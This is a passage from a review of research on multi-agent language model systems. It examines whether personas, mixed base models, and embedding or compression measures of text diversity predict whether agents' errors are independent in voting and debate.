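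Long outputs make the problem worse. In the calculation with 200-word rationales, three agents can write identical reasoning but give three different final numbers, with a self-BLEU of 0.995. If they did this on every question, which is possible, at most one of them would be right each time. In practice, agents that write the same reasoning probably reach the same conclusion most of the time, so near-identical text is a good reason to suspect redundancy. A developer can easily check for it without an answer key by extracting the conclusions and comparing them.

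## Personas on one base model: more varied text, and how much independence

Personas are an easy way to make agents write differently. A developer keeps the same base model and adds a sentence or two to each agent's instructions, making one a sceptic, one an expert and one a beginner. Their outputs may look like the work of three authors. Patel measured how similar the texts of three such agents remained, but not how often the agents failed together.

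Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for treating varied text as a sign of useful variety. They tested voting and debate on seven benchmarks, and across their experiments, teams with a higher K\* (the Vendi score with a cosine kernel) tended to be more accurate.

### Agents as channels of evidence

In this theory, each output is evidence about the right answer. Someone who has read only the question is uncertain about the answer, and each output may reduce that uncertainty. A new output contributes only the information that the earlier ones lacked, so an agent that repeats its teammates contributes nothing. The contributions can never add up to more than the original uncertainty.

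This explains why copies of one agent soon stop helping, and why the theory is based on the number of effective channels instead of the number of agents. In the bound, α is each channel's chance of uncovering a given piece of missing evidence. At α = 0.3, one channel is expected to remove at least 30% of the uncertainty, two channels at least 51%, and four at least 76%, so each new channel adds less than the one before.

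The result depends on α as much as on K, the number of channels. Four channels with an α of 0.05 guarantee only 19%, less than a single channel with an α of 0.3. K\* estimates the number of channels, but there is no similar estimate of α. A persona that only changes how an agent writes about the problem, without helping to answer it, can raise K\* as much as one that uncovers a missing fact.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues built teams of 2 to 16 agents from three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The correlation between K\* and accuracy was 0.39, far higher than when they shuffled the data at random. With another encoder it was 0.23. The number of agents and the type of team explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, and adding K\* raised this to 21%.

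However, that prediction did not account for the task. Typical accuracy ranged from about 50% on formal logic questions to about 90% on school word problems, so much of the variance lies between tasks. Anything that makes a task easier and spreads out the embeddings of its answers would produce a correlation between K\* and accuracy, even if raising K\* within a task had no effect on accuracy. Comparing teams on the same task is more informative.

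### Personas and base models, apart and together

The study allows this comparison because it tested four versions of the teams, with or without different personas and with or without different base models. Results for teams on a single base model are averages over the three models. The table shows the results on ARC, a set of school science questions, when the agents voted.

| Team | K\* | Change in K\* | Accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
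|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.201 | | 81.3% | |
| One model, different personas | 1.349 | +0.149 | 81.5% | +0.2 |
| Different models, no personas | 1.245 | +0.044 | 83.8% | +2.5 |
| Different models and personas | 1.521 | +0.321 | 87.5% | +6.1 |

Personas raised K\* more than three times as much as different base models did, but they raised accuracy less than a tenth as much. A developer who used K\* to choose between three personas on one model and three models without personas would have picked the personas, which were less accurate. The same happened under debate, where personas raised K\* by 0.152 while accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Different models raised K\* by only 0.049, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

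The ARC percentages are consistent with a 126-question test, on which 2.5 points would be only about three questions. But the averages over all seven tasks show the same pattern. With voting, the best accuracy at any team size was 65.5% for one model without personas, 66.0% with personas, 71.5% with different models and 76.9% with both.

Personas on a single model did help on the formal logic questions. With four or more agents, they raised the vote's accuracy by 6 to 12 points on Qwen and by 10 to 12 on Llama, but hardly at all on Mistral. The average over seven tasks rose by only about half a point, so the other six tasks together must have gained little or nothing.

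The paper's main table on personas shows larger gains. With voting, the gains listed for the seven tasks average between 4.4 and 6.1 points, depending on team size. (The table's own row of averages shows gains of up to 8.6 points, which the rows for individual tasks do not support.) The gains are larger because every team in the table already mixes the three base models, so the table compares mixed teams with and without personas. On ARC, adding personas raised accuracy by 3.7 points for mixed models and by 0.2 for a single model. The larger gains are evidence that personas can improve a team of different models, but they do not show that personas make agents on one model independent.

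### Where a gain in accuracy can come from

Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not error correlation, and personas can raise accuracy without making errors more independent. This is clearest in teams of two, where the voters either agree or tie. If the system breaks ties at random, its expected accuracy is the average of the two agents' individual accuracies, regardless of how correlated their errors are. Personas improved the two-agent teams in the main table by 4.4 points on average, so they must have raised the agents' average individual accuracy, unless the tie-breaking rule favoured the better agent.

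In one extreme example, two identical gpt-5-mini agents got none of the formal logic questions right, but two with different prompts got 35.7% right. These questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the original prompt produced answers the scoring program could not read. The new prompts evidently fixed a problem in each agent, so the improvement has little to do with diversity.

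The same reasoning applies to the paper's best-known claim, that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones. Two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7% on the seven tasks, and 16 identical agents averaged 65.3%. But the 65.3% is an average over all three models, including the weakest. Two agents chosen from the better models could beat that average even if they made the same mistakes.

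The gain from mixing base models also doesn't prove that their errors are independent. Suppose three models are right on 90%, 85% and 60% of the questions, and the weaker models also miss every question that a stronger one misses. The majority is right whenever the middle model is, so it scores 85%, almost seven points above the average of 78.3%, even though the errors overlap as much as they can. On formal logic, voting teams of mixed models with personas scored between 1.6 points less and 4.0 points more than the best same-size single-model team with personas, a less impressive margin than in the comparison with the average.

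### Variety among right and wrong answers

To find out which kind of variety helps, Yang and colleagues calculated K\* separately for each team's outputs with right answers and those with wrong answers. Using K\* for the right outputs instead of K\* for all outputs raised the share of variance explained from 21% to 39%. Adding K\* for the wrong outputs made almost no difference. They conclude that only diversity among correct lines of reasoning reliably improves performance.

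This split requires an answer key, so it removes the main advantage of K\*, that developers can calculate it without one. The correlation is also stronger partly because K\* tends to rise with the number of outputs, and a more accurate team has more right answers to count. Suppose 16 agents answer a question, 12 of them correctly, and every pair of outputs has a cosine of 0.9. K\* is then 1.69 for the 12 right answers and 1.42 for the four wrong ones, even though the right answers are no more varied than the wrong ones. The paper's rule of thumb, that teams do well when K\* is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, partly restates that they do well when most agents are right.

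Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory assumes that α is fixed and that evidence comes in independent pieces. K\* depends on the encoder, and it predicts accuracy better on reasoning tasks than on tasks that mainly require knowledge. They mostly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and say that the results may not carry over to larger models, agents that use tools, or other ways of combining answers.

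They recommend personas that encourage different ways of solving a problem, such as algebra and geometry. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this idea by comparing ordinary debate, in which all agents reason step by step, with debate in which each agent has to use a different reasoning strategy. Across 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, debate with different strategies scored higher in three, lower in ten and the same in two. It never scored higher on the school word problems, which can usually be solved by several methods. Each result comes from three samples of 100 problems, so the small differences mean little individually, but together the results show no sign of a general benefit.

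### How strongly the errors of personas correlate

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured the correlation directly. Three agents running on GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and missing support. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejected a claim mainly when the evidence contradicted it or clearly fell short. The domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. The agents first judged separately, then read each other's arguments and could change their verdicts. A fixed rule adopted any verdict that at least two of them shared.

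The test used 1,950 examples, half supported and half unsupported, from six datasets and ran each example in all six speaking orders. The table shows the correctness correlation φ for each pair of agents.

| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed (four claims joined into one) | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
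| RAGTruth (text written from retrieved sources) | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| WiCE (claims in Wikipedia) | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |
| All six pooled | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 |

The three pooled figures average 0.67, so the three agents are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. The advocate and the expert had different instructions, but on most datasets they were right and wrong on nearly the same examples. If the verdicts come from the second round, some of the correlation may be due to the discussion, since each agent had by then read the others' arguments.

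The team recognised only 3.8% of the supported examples in Composed, so its agents must have rejected almost everything. This probably explains the near-perfect correlations on that dataset, because agents that reject everything all fail on the supported half and all succeed on the other half.

The sceptic differed most from the advocate on WiCE and SciFact. The sceptic is instructed to require more support before accepting a claim, so it tends to reject supported claims, while the advocate tends to accept unsupported ones. These mistakes fall on different examples, which lowers φ. Ji interprets much of the team's behaviour as this kind of shift in the threshold for accepting a claim, and found little sign that agents contributed new evidence.

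A change in threshold can lower φ a great deal even if two agents read the evidence identically. Suppose they judge 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims and agree on the strength of the evidence for each. The sceptic sets a high bar, wrongly rejecting 15 supported claims and wrongly accepting five unsupported ones. The advocate sets a low bar, wrongly rejecting five supported claims and wrongly accepting 15 unsupported ones. Any claim that clears the high bar also clears the low one, so both agents make the sceptic's five false acceptances and the advocate's five false rejections. Each agent is wrong on 20 claims and they share ten of these errors, so φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375, which happens to be the figure for SciFact.

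If a third agent reads the evidence in the same way but sets its threshold between the other two, the majority verdict always matches that agent's, so the vote is exactly as accurate as that agent alone. A low φ between a sceptic and an advocate can therefore come from opposite biases, and a developer could get the same benefit as the vote by giving one agent a better threshold. The middle threshold may be hard to find without a vote, but the other two agents add no evidence.

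Ji also used an automated search to rewrite the three personas. On 120 new examples, the original team was right on 53.3% and the best of seven rewritten versions on 59.2%. The seven extra right answers were all on examples where the original team had declined to give a verdict. The best version got every example right that any other rewritten version did, so no vote among the seven could have improved on it. The original team and all seven rewrites failed on the remaining 49 examples. The gain is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing seven versions.

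These results show that the errors of personas on one model can be strongly correlated, but not how much the personas reduced the correlation. Measuring the reduction would require the φ of three agents on the same model without personas, which the study does not include. Its comparison with a single agent does not isolate the effect of the personas either, because that agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini.

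### Other measurements of shared error

Some personas seem to share fewer errors than others. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had 31 personas choose which of two stories was more similar to a third. Eighteen were "practitioners", many with a specific method or viewpoint, such as a feminist literary critic or a data scientist. The other 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver or a nurse. On 200 items, the average φ was 0.388 between practitioners and 0.461 between lay people.

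The formula for effective votes gives about 2.4 votes for the 18 practitioners and about 2.0 for the 13 lay people. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually (71.0% compared with 71.7%) but slightly more accurate as a group (76.0% compared with 75.3%). The group's lead of 0.7 points on 200 items is only one or two stories, so it is weak evidence.

These correlations may not describe personas on one base model. Every persona ran on three models, and its average accuracy across them was between 63.6% and 67.7%. The figures of 71.0% and 71.7% are higher, possibly because each persona's three answers were combined into one before the comparison. Upravitelev and colleagues also report votes on each model separately. With all 31 personas, the vote beat the average persona by 5.2 points on Qwen3 14B, 2.6 on Gemma 3 27B and 3.8 on gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen vote was right 74.3% of the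 time, whereas a vote of 31 independent voters with the Qwen personas' average accuracy, 69.1%, would be right about 99% of the time.

On gpt-oss-20b, the personas disagreed so often that at least one was right on 99.8% of the items, yet the majority was right on only 60.8%. With two options per item, 31 random guesses would also almost always include a right answer. Some of the variety on this model may have been little more than guessing.

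Using different base models doesn't guarantee low correlations between errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.529 to 0.689 between the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama when they decided how prediction markets should be settled. The paper attributes many of the shared failures to retrieved evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. These correlations are higher than the φ between the sceptic and the advocate on WiCE, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that personas are better than separate models.

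*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared language models on the same task, judging which of two responses is better. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, so they shared fewer errors, but still far more than independent judges would. The paper found that changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate shared errors.

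### Different behaviour with little gain in accuracy

Personas can change how agents behave towards each other without improving the result. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), Borchers, Tajik and colleagues had pairs of agents label 579 passages from online mathematics lessons with codes such as "greeting" and "instruction". Each agent had a bold, empathetic or neutral persona. If the two still disagreed after a discussion, a third, neutral agent decided.

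Pairing different personas lowered the odds of immediate agreement by 20% to 46% in four of the six models tested. Mixed personas had no significant effect on how often the final codes matched those of human experts, so less immediate agreement is not a reliable sign of useful diversity. Of 432 comparisons between the team and a single agent, 70 showed a statistically significant difference, and 65 of these favoured the single agent. The five that favoured the team all involved one model and one code.

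However, accuracy was an insensitive measure in this study because each decision was whether a given code applied, and most codes are rare. At the frequencies Borchers and colleagues report, a program that never assigned any code would agree with the human experts on about 92% of decisions, while the best model agreed on 90%. A benefit confined to rare codes could easily go unnoticed in this average, so the lack of a significant effect does not rule one out.

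Personas also did not help in Wang and colleagues' review system, where one agent writes an answer, others review it and another decides whether to send it back. Giving the reviewers roles such as "conservative" or "aggressive" lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark and raised it in three, all on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on average.

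Wang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' comments already varied by chance and that the personas added little variety. They also found that aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers, which sometimes led the system to replace them with wrong ones. This resembles the effect of the sceptic's high threshold. The reviewers do not vote on the answer, so the experiment shows how personas affect the quality of feedback but not how correlated the reviewers' errors are.

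### When a persona changes the conclusion

Personas do change what agents conclude on questions of opinion. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) asked seven models 100 questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and the economy. It used twenty personas, each in four versions ranging from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words.

The study reduced the influence of style before measuring diversity. A language model extracted the opinions from each response and left out facts, practical advice and remarks about the persona. An encoder then embedded each opinion separately. This kept, for example, a pirate's greeting or a professor's long introduction from counting as a different view.

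Naming an occupation raised the average distance between opinions on all seven models. The gain was about 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative, a short personality description such as analytical and cautious. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. Adding age, race and other demographic details to the occupation did not reliably increase the distance, and on three models reduced it. Responses generated with a full biography contained about 40% fewer opinions than those generated without a persona, but in samples of equal size, their opinions fell into 13% to 61% more categories.

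The distances still come from embeddings, and Yao acknowledges that irrelevant or implausible opinions could raise the scores. But given the extraction step, much of the increase was probably in the opinions and not just the wording. Personas with full biographies increased the number of opinion categories by 46% when agents answered alone, but by only 15% when they talked in a group.

Even on opinions, 20 personas are not equivalent to 20 independent people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared people who shared a sex, age group, education level and region with personas matched in the same way. Two such people chose the same pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time, while two such personas on GPT-6-sol did so 46% to 47% of the time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas' answers on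 unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. The personas gave different answers, but much of what they said seems to have followed from a few labels in their instructions.

### What separates the tasks

The results probably differ because some personas contain something that bears on the answer and others don't. Telling a model "you are an elementary school teacher" gives it a reason to weigh some considerations more heavily on a question about social policy, but no new information about which material conducts electricity. A "careful logician" and an "expert mathematician" on the same base model have the same knowledge and gaps, so on a school science question they may make the same mistake in different words.

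In tasks that lie in between, a persona can affect the verdict in borderline cases. It can set how much support is enough when agents judge whether evidence supports a claim, or which aspects matter when they compare stories. The errors of different personas may then overlap less. Whether this improves a vote also depends on the answer key. In the story study, the feminist critic and the gender analyst were among the least accurate personas, but Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that these personas' readings may have been valid but different from the data labellers'.

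This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the studies differ in their models, tasks and measures. The large gains on formal logic do not fit it easily, because those questions have settled answers. Instructions to reason like a logician might have made the agents more careful, which would have raised their individual accuracy but not necessarily their independence.

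The obvious test is to compare how differently personas write with how often they fail together, but no published study appears to have measured both text diversity and error correlation on the same persona runs. Yang and colleagues measured text diversity and accuracy, while Upravitelev and colleagues measured error correlation without a text diversity score. Ji came closest, calculating φ for each pair of personas and embedding their arguments, but used the embeddings to see how much the second round of discussion added to the first.

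Such a test would need one base model, questions with an answer key, and agents both with and without personas. The agents without personas are needed as a baseline for how much the text of two runs of the same agent differs and how correlated their errors are. Comparing text distance with φ for every pair would then show whether the personas that write most differently also share the fewest errors. Ji's three pairs of agents on six datasets would be enough for a small first attempt, but not for separating the effect of the personas from ordinary variation between runs.

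## Comparing text distance with shared failure across 38 models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write, then checked whether the pairs that wrote most differently were less likely to give the same wrong answers. The 38 models form 703 pairs. They did not make this comparison for personas on one model.

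Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0. The errors came from ten separate benchmarks, including school word problems, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model answered every benchmark question five times. Because the two sets of texts are separate, two models cannot look similar merely because they gave the same answer to a benchmark question.

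The experiment therefore tests whether differences in general writing habits predict differences in errors. It does not test exactly what most developers do, which is to score the diversity of the outputs on the questions the agents have to answer.

### The prompts and the embedding distance

The prompts come from *Artificial Hivemind*, for which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 responses from each and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

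Responses to different prompts had cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, but they were about different subjects. Jiang and colleagues call this range a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of the same models' responses that answered one prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median cosine of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models does not show that they had the same ideas.

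Tieman and Markou calculate embedding distance much as Jiang and colleagues do, but with a smaller encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For each prompt, they average the cosine similarities between two models' responses. They then average these figures over the 100 prompts and subtract the result from one to get the pair's semantic distance.

### Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance

To measure shared failure, Tieman and Markou pair each of one model's five answers to a question with each of the other model's five, which gives up to 25 pairings. Across all questions in a benchmark, they count the pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer and divide by the number in which at least one model is wrong. For the two agents in the table of 100 questions, this wrong-answer agreement was 9 out of 30, or 30%.

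Some agreement would happen by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, the expected agreement is

h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The fraction is the share of pairings with at least one error in which both models would be wrong if they erred independently. The other factor, h, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models. In the table of 100 questions the fraction is 0.044/0.376, or 0.117. If h is 0.5, the expected agreement is 0.059. The chance-corrected agreement is the excess over this figure, as a share of the largest possible excess:

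(0.30 − 0.059) / (1 − 0.059) ≈ 0.26

The chance that two failing models give the same wrong answer has to be estimated separately for each question, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Most models that fail the bat-and-ball puzzle will probably answer 10 cents, so agreement on that answer is little evidence that two models are unusually alike. On a question with three equally tempting wrong options, two failing models would match by chance only a third of the time. Using one third as the baseline for every four-option question would therefore make any pair of models appear to agree more than chance if their errors happened to fall on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

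This correction accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for unequal difficulty, because p₁ and p₂ are averages over a whole benchmark. The agent in the first section answered 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. If all models that fail a question give the same wrong answer (h = 1), two runs of this agent would still have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47, only because both usually fail the hard questions. An agreement above zero is therefore not evidence that two models are especially alike. Comparing one pair's agreement with another's is more informative, because all the pairs answer much the same questions.

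### What embedding distance predicted

The comparison also has to control for accuracy, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes, and these models may also write differently from weaker ones. Tieman and Markou use a partial rank correlation. They rank the 703 pairs of models on text distance, shared failure, average accuracy and the gap between the two models' accuracies. They then remove whatever the two accuracy ranks predict from the distance and shared-failure ranks, and correlate what remains.

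The partial rank correlation between semantic distance and shared failure was −0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.108 to +0.070. If greater semantic distance reduced shared failure, the correlation would be clearly negative. Even −0.108, the most favourable end of the interval, would be a weak correlation.

Grouping the pairs by distance leads to the same conclusion. The average chance-corrected agreement was 0.141 among the pairs with the smallest semantic distances and 0.139 among those with the largest. A developer who used this embedding distance to pick a pair of these models would have gained practically no protection against shared errors.

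### Compression as a measure of distance

Tieman and Markou wanted to test the normalised compression distance, another measure that uses only the models' text. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, calculate it from the sizes of two files compressed separately and together. It is based on the idea that two texts have more in common if a short program can turn one into the other. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest such program in general, so the practical version uses the output of an ordinary compression program instead, as *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) explains.

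Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed sizes of two texts, and C(xy) the compressed size of the second text joined to the end of the first. Then

NCD = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

Suppose the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 850 bytes together, one text hardly helps to compress the other, and the distance is (850 − 400)/500 = 0.90. If they compress to 560 bytes together, the distance is 0.32.

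This differs from the compression ratio, which measures repetition in a whole set of outputs. The choice of compressor also matters. Tieman and Markou use PPMd, which predicts each byte (one character in plain English text) from the preceding ones and improves its predictions as it reads. In their tests on artificial sequences, PPMd was better than gzip at using shared tendencies for certain bytes to follow others, even when the sequences had no phrases in common.

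Compression also depends on text length and character frequency. Tieman and Markou use a four-step shuffling control to separate these effects from that of character order.

1. Shuffle the bytes of every response at random, 20 times. Each shuffled copy has the same length and the same characters as the original, but no words.
2. Calculate compression distances between the shuffled copies in the same way as for the real responses.
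3. For each prompt, fit a straight line that predicts the 703 real distances from the shuffled ones.
4. Subtract the prediction from the real distance, and average the remainders over the 100 prompts.

The result is positive if two models' texts are farther apart than their lengths and characters predict, and negative if they are closer. For example, Granite and Hermes had a raw compression distance of 0.675, almost the same as the 0.678 for GPT-5.6 and Grok. After the subtraction, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second +0.013. In the excerpts shown, Granite and Hermes wrote closely matching one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and Grok expressed a similar meaning in very different amounts of detail.

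The remainder reflects byte order, which covers much more than word order. Shuffling bytes breaks up the words themselves, so the remainder also includes vocabulary, phrasing, punctuation and layout. This helps explain why its rank correlation with semantic distance is 0.789, higher than the 0.662 for the raw compression distance.

| Partial rank correlation with shared failure | Accuracy held fixed | Accuracy and the other measure held fixed |
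|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | −0.019 | +0.160 |
| Raw compression distance | +0.101 | |
| Compression distance of shuffled texts | +0.150 | |
| Part that depends on order | −0.148 | −0.216 |

In the last column, "the other measure" means semantic distance when the result is for the order-dependent part, and vice versa. Pairs with a larger raw compression distance shared slightly more failures. Pairs with a larger order-dependent part shared fewer failures, with a 95% interval for the correlation from −0.245 to −0.050. With semantic distance also held fixed, the interval ran from −0.309 to −0.122, and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452.

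So the text of these models does contain some information about which pairs fail together, though not enough to determine their correctness correlation. Embedding distance fails partly because it does not extract this information.

The relation was weak, however. A correlation of −0.148 accounts for about 2% of the variance in ranks. Assuming a normal distribution, if two pairs of models are equally accurate, the pair with the greater order-dependent distance will share fewer failures about 55% of the time. For semantic distance, the figure is 51%. The effect looks larger in averages over many pairs. Average shared failure fell by 48%, from 0.167 in the lowest band of order-dependent distance to 0.086 in the highest, but this comparison does not hold accuracy fixed.

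### Why a positive coefficient does not mean harm

When only accuracy is held fixed, semantic distance has practically no association with shared failure. When the order-dependent part is also held fixed, the correlation is +0.160, with an interval from +0.074 to +0.246. This positive figure comes from the overlap between the two measures, so it does not show that models whose text differs more in meaning fail together more often.

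We can reproduce it from three numbers. The order-dependent part has a correlation of −0.148 with shared failure and 0.789 with semantic distance. If semantic distance were related to failure only through this overlap, its own correlation with failure would be about −0.148 × 0.789 = −0.117. The observed figure was −0.019, which is 0.098 higher. The standard formula for a partial correlation divides this difference by a number that shrinks as the overlap grows:

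(−0.019 + 0.117) / √((1 − 0.148²)(1 − 0.789²)) ≈ +0.16

This matches the published coefficient. The same formula gives −0.22 for the order-dependent part, so the overlap also accounts for that part's change from −0.148 to −0.216.

The positive coefficient describes pairs whose responses differ more in meaning than their order-dependent distance would suggest. Holding order-dependent distance fixed leaves only about 37% of the variance in the ranks of semantic distance. The remainder might reflect differences in length or in the characters used, since those were associated with more shared failure, but Tieman and Markou do not test this. They say that the coefficient does not imply that semantic diversity is generally harmful. A developer who chooses models by embedding distance alone is using all of semantic distance, including the part that overlaps with the better measure, and on these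 benchmarks semantic distance as a whole neither helped nor harmed.

### How much weight the result can bear

The study tested embedding distance with only one encoder, and not a strong one. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, it is intended for sentences and short paragraphs and by default ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, which in English is somewhat more than 1,000 characters. A copy on Hugging Face lists about 22.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Half of the responses were longer than 664 bytes and a quarter were longer than 1,302, so at the default setting the encoder would have missed the end of at least a quarter of them. The compression measure used the full text of every response. A larger encoder that did the same might well perform better.

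The semantic distances also covered a narrow range, from 0.159 to 0.388, which makes a relation harder to detect. Part of each distance comes from variation within each model rather than differences between the two. Averaged over every combination of responses to a prompt, the cosine distance between two models is very nearly the average of their within-model distances plus a term for how far apart their mean embeddings are. A model whose responses vary a lot will therefore seem distant from every other model. Responses from the same model to the same prompt were 0.197 apart on average. Subtracting the within-model distances would give a cleaner test. The order-dependent measure may have a similar problem, since more than half of the variance in its ranks came from characteristics of individual models.

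A wide spread of embeddings might not reflect a wide range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the cosine between two responses' embeddings only modestly predicts whether they express the same idea. When they asked 15 models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling images, the effective rank of the pooled responses rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. However, the most common idea did lose some of its share, and the labelling model left many more responses unclassified. The null result for embedding distance may therefore reflect what embeddings measure more than whether models with different ideas make different mistakes.

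The positive finding for compression is also less certain than its interval of −0.309 to −0.122 suggests. That interval reflects variation between the ten benchmarks, all of which involve the same 38 models. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks. The result also depends on how the analysis adjusts for accuracy. With only accuracy held fixed, the correlation is −0.148 using ranks, −0.026 using raw accuracy figures, and −0.110 allowing for a curved relation with accuracy. Tieman and Markou argue that the data support using ranks. Their main result hardly changes under two alternative formulas for combining the compressed sizes, but they have not repeated the failure analysis with another compressor.

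Both measures may also partly reflect which models are related. Models from one company may share training data and so have similar writing habits and similar gaps in knowledge. The analysis does not control for company or model family, so a developer might learn as much from the models' names as from compressing 5,000 responses from each.

The study is an observational preprint. It does not show that making a model write differently would change its errors, or that a team of distant models would vote more accurately. It also does not cover personas on one base model. Order-dependent distance might predict shared failure even less well among those personas, because they all have the same training.

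### Different programs that fail the same tests

Computer programs also let researchers measure separately how different outputs look and how differently they fail. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program for the same task, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that such programs often fail on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues applied the idea to twelve language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The models wrote solutions to 224 problems in five programming languages, using three prompts, one of which asked for unconventional solutions.

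Nogueira and colleagues measured structural similarity with CodeBLEU, which combines shared n-grams with similarities in syntax and in how data moves through a program. They also counted how often two programs failed the same tests. If two programs each fail three out of ten tests independently, they should share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On ordinary tests, the number of shared failures was 2.04 standard deviations higher than expected, which would be about 2.3 in total in this example. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average excess was 3.39 standard deviations.

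Model choice affected both structure and failures. In C++, programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models, and they also shared more failures. Changing the prompt had little effect on either. In these comparisons, structural variety and varied failures went together, but the comparison between languages gave the opposite result. Python programs had a much lower average similarity than C++ programs (0.41 compared with 0.58), yet they shared more failures with each other than programs in any other language did. CodeBLEU scores may not be comparable between languages, but a developer who treated low similarity as a sign of independence would have been wrong here.

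Majority voting raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% for single programs to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that voting with three programs achieved 0.43 of the gain expected if programs failed independently, and voting with five achieved 0.44. When all five programs came from a single model, voting achieved 0.24. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so part of the shortfall comes from hard tests that many programs fail. Even the best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 of the stronger model alone.

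The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which required checking whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault, which was that they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the arrangement of the values. Different patterns of failure can therefore have a common cause, which might produce identical failures on another set of tests.

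### Shared choices without shared knowledge

Models can also make the same choices when no answer is correct. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. The highest value of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for how often each model picks each letter, was 0.35. If both models in that pair used the four letters equally often, they would make the same choice on about 51% of strings, compared with 25% by chance.

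A common preference for one letter cannot explain this agreement, because the correction removes its effect. The models must have reacted similarly to something in the strings, perhaps particular characters. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from a model's design and training rather than from specific facts. The outputs contained only a letter, so comparing the models' prose would not have revealed these tendencies directly.

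The same researchers asked five models yes-or-no questions 25 times each at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The most common answer differed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of model-question pairs. This result is consistent with the earlier evidence that temperature affects wording more than conclusions. However, the temperature change was modest and the questions had only two possible answers, so answers might change more often on other tasks. Pooling 125 votes from all five models did not consistently improve accuracy across four sets of questions.

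The random strings show that the models' choices are correlated but not that their errors are, and the highest figure for any pair was 0.35. Similar habits would cause shared errors only when the models are unsure of the answer and the habits favour a wrong one.

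## Measuring independence from right and wrong answers

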